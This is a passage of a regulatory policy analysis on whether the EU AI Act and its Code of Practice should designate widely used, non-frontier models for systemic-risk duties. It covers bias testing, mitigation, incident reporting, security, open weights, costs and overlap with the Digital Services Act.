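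However, the Code is voluntary, so a provider designated for reach could propose its own way of complying, focused on bias and reliability, and the Commission could accept it. The Commission would then have to decide what counts as good compliance with little guidance from the Code.

### Testing and mitigation

Adversarial testing is a poor way to find a small bias in how a model handles complaints. Suppose the model marks as unfounded 10% of justified complaints in fluent German and 11% of equally justified complaints in imperfect German. Testers who try a few hundred adversarial prompts will probably miss the difference. A simple comparison would need about 15,000 complaints from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If firms receive two million justified complaints a year in imperfect German, the difference means that the model wrongly marks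 20,000 more of them as unfounded than it would at the rate for fluent German.

The wider duty to evaluate the model is more useful, because a provider can write the same complaints in both styles and compare the results. The Code also requires tests to match the expected context of use. If the provider knows about the software that ranks the hospitals' referrals, it would have to test the model in that software on realistic referrals.

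If the provider does accept that biased complaint handling is a systemic risk, the duty to mitigate it could help a great deal. The Code normally requires providers to define risk levels by capability, which makes little sense for bias, but it allows other criteria for risks outside the four named ones. The provider could, for example, set a maximum difference of 0.2 percentage points between the two groups. It would then have to correct the model or restrict its use until the model met that standard. One correction could protect the customers of all 50,000 firms, whereas each firm acting alone would first have to discover the fault.

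Mitigation does less to reduce the hospitals' dependence on the model. Better training could reduce ranking errors, but it can't give a hospital a backup system or staff who still know how to sort referrals by hand. The most drastic measure in the Code is to withdraw the model, which would cause the outage that the hospitals fear. Article 55 does not require a provider to keep a model running, give notice before retiring it or help customers to switch. Financial regulation addresses part of this problem on the customer's side, by having banks record whether they have an exit plan.

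The European Commission's chapter also lets a provider do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which may be one of its own models from before the Code's publication. The provider can then skip outside evaluators and the public summary of its risk report. The comparison relies heavily on benchmark scores for capabilities. A new model with 20 million users could therefore count as similarly safe to an old one that had 10,000, although the Code excludes models when there are other reasonable grounds to think the risk has grown. The Commission could insist that a much larger audience is such a ground, but this isn't stated in the text.

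The Code's deadlines also don't suit models designated for reach. The Code calls for a full risk assessment before release, and for a finished safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. A model designated for reach is already on the market, and its provider may never have had to notify the Commission, so the Commission would have to set a different timetable.

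### Incident reports and security

Under the Code, providers have two days to file a first incident report after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

If a patient died because the model ranked a referral too low, one of these reports would let the AI Office ask whether the other 39 hospitals had the same problem. But if the software failed for six hours and then recovered, the provider might have nothing to report unless someone was harmed, because the disruption was serious but arguably not irreversible.

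Bias rarely produces an incident that anyone recognises. A customer whose complaint is rejected can't tell that the model rejects similar complaints slightly too often. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of cases, so regular testing would do more to detect it than a deadline for reporting incidents.

The cybersecurity duties fit the risks of wide use least well. The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but less sense for tampering, because someone who secretly altered the example model could affect 50,000 firms and 40 hospitals at once. The exempted measures include checking training data for signs of tampering. Article 55 has no such exemption, so the Commission could still ask for this protection, though a provider might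 reply that it had done all the Code requires.

### What a provider can know and control

A provider that runs its own model can see which accounts use it and, subject to contracts and privacy law, what they send. It can also change the model for all users at once. But if a software company uses the model to rank referral letters from one to five, the provider may see only the letter and the ranking. It doesn't see whether a doctor checked the ranking or how long the patient waited.

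The Code takes account of these limits. A provider must explain its assumptions about how customers will build the model into their products, and update its risk report if use changes materially. It must also keep a detailed description of how the model is built into AI systems, as far as it knows. It must monitor the model in its own products. For other companies' products, the Code suggests methods such as collecting user feedback, talking to affected groups and watching public forums. The Code does not require the provider to find out whether hospitals rely on the model, although a provider doing a good assessment would ask.

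With open weights, the provider loses most of its control. It could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't make the hospitals' software suppliers install it. Some suppliers might have good reason to wait, because they had spent months testing the old version and would have to test the new one before using it on patients. Others could retrain the model and reintroduce the bias.

Designating an open model mostly improves future versions and the information that comes with them. The case for designation is stronger when one company runs the model and can correct it centrally. But central control also creates a risk for critical services, because an overnight change that removes the bias from complaints could also alter the ranking of referrals before any hospital has checked the results.

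### Costs, commercial success and regulatory attention

Röttger and colleagues warn that a criterion based on reach could burden more providers, but they don't estimate the cost. A company can have many business customers but little revenue. If 10,000 firms each pay €20 a month, the company's annual revenue is €2.4 million. Compliance costing €1 million a year would take about 42% of that, compared with 0.1% for a company with revenue of €1 billion.

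The Code lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, write shorter risk reports, ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation and make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee. They still have to do the testing, though tests for dangerous abilities should be fairly quick for a model of ordinary capability. The Commission can also decline to designate a model when the cost would be out of proportion to the risk.

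Designation for reach can also look like a penalty on success, because companies choose whether to train a model above the compute threshold, but customers decide how popular a model becomes. Two companies could sell equally biased models, and only the one with more customers would have to pay for the extra work. This difference is reasonable because the more popular model's bias affects more people. It is harder to justify for a free open model, because the duties would fall on a developer who may earn nothing while cloud companies profit from running the model.

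A more serious objection is that designating models for reach would draw the AI Office's attention away from the frontier. The experts who led the drafting of the Code supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also warned that nobody at the office had the job of tracking developments at the frontier. The office now follows these developments. According to Uuk, it presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's advisory forum in November 2026. Designating a few models for reach, and assigning separate staff to them, would take less attention from the frontier than setting a low threshold that covered dozens of models.

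The expertise exists, but much of it is outside the office. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on another workshop, about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The Code accepts a relevant doctorate, a published testing method or three years' experience as signs that an evaluator is qualified, so a specialist in discrimination can qualify just as a virologist can. The office could also work with national equality bodies and with the Commission staff who supervise online platforms.

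Röttger and colleagues also object that a focus on bias could make the rules more contentious where people see bias as a social or political matter rather than a technical one. The objection applies more to some biases than to others. Evaluators don't have to take a political side to measure whether equally justified complaints get different results. Deciding how a neutral model should answer a question about immigration is much harder, and a regulator that tried would invite accusations of controlling opinion.

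### Overlap with platform rules

Some widely used models already run inside services covered by the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms and search engines to assess risks such as discrimination and harm to elections. Recital 118 of the AI Act suggests that, for models embedded in these services, the AI Act's corresponding obligations should be presumed fulfilled unless significant systemic risks emerge that the platform rules do not cover.

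This weakens the case for designating a model because it powers a popular chatbot. If the chatbot is part of a designated search engine, the provider may already have to check its answers for bias, and designating the model could mean a second report on the same problem. But the platform's assessment wouldn't show how the same model handles complaints for 50,000 firms or ranks referrals in 40 hospitals. Hacker and colleagues distinguish platform rules, which deal with risks that spread among users, from the AI Act, which deals with risks that spread from a model into the products built on it.

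They also doubt that two separate assessments are enough, even for a single service. A model may give one person a slanted answer, which a platform's recommendation system may then show to a million. They propose a joint analysis of how the model changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's, and which risks arise only from the combination. This would reduce duplication and might catch problems that the separate assessments miss. A joint analysis is harder when different companies own the model and the platform, because each would need information the other may regard as a trade secret.

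### Separating the risk from the models that carry duties

Many of these mismatches arise because the Act uses the same definition of systemic risk both to help decide which models belong to the class and to limit the risks that their providers must assess. Hacker and colleagues propose defining systemic risk separately from choosing which providers have extra duties. Lawmakers could then openly justify limiting the duties on practical grounds, such as giving everyone a clear boundary or concentrating enforcement where risks are most likely.

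If the definition no longer depended on the most advanced models, the provider in the example could not dismiss biased complaint handling on the ground that older models do the same. The change would also affect models already in the class because of their training compute. Many of these have large audiences, and their providers would have to take ordinary bias and false statements seriously. This might do more to reduce harms from wide use than designating a few extra models.

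The proposal would not necessarily cover the example model, though, because none of the limits that Hacker and colleagues suggest measures use or dependence. Lawmakers would have to add such a criterion. Otherwise, a popular model behind the frontier could pose a systemic risk as the law defines it and still have no extra duties.

Once lawmakers had separated the two questions, they could also vary the duties according to the reason for designation, though Hacker and colleagues do not propose this. A provider designated for wide use might have to test for bias on large, realistic samples and publish the results. One designated because hospitals depend on its model might have to give six months' notice before retiring a version and tell customers about changes in advance. Neither provider would need to meet frontier-level security requirements against theft if its model were much less capable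 than frontier models.

A wider definition would make the duties less predictable. Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that adding more risks to fundamental rights during the negotiations on the Code would have made providers' costs harder to calculate. Lawmakers could reduce the uncertainty by listing the harms covered, as the Digital Services Act does, but critics of that Act say its open-ended list leaves too much to political pressure and bargaining with the platforms.
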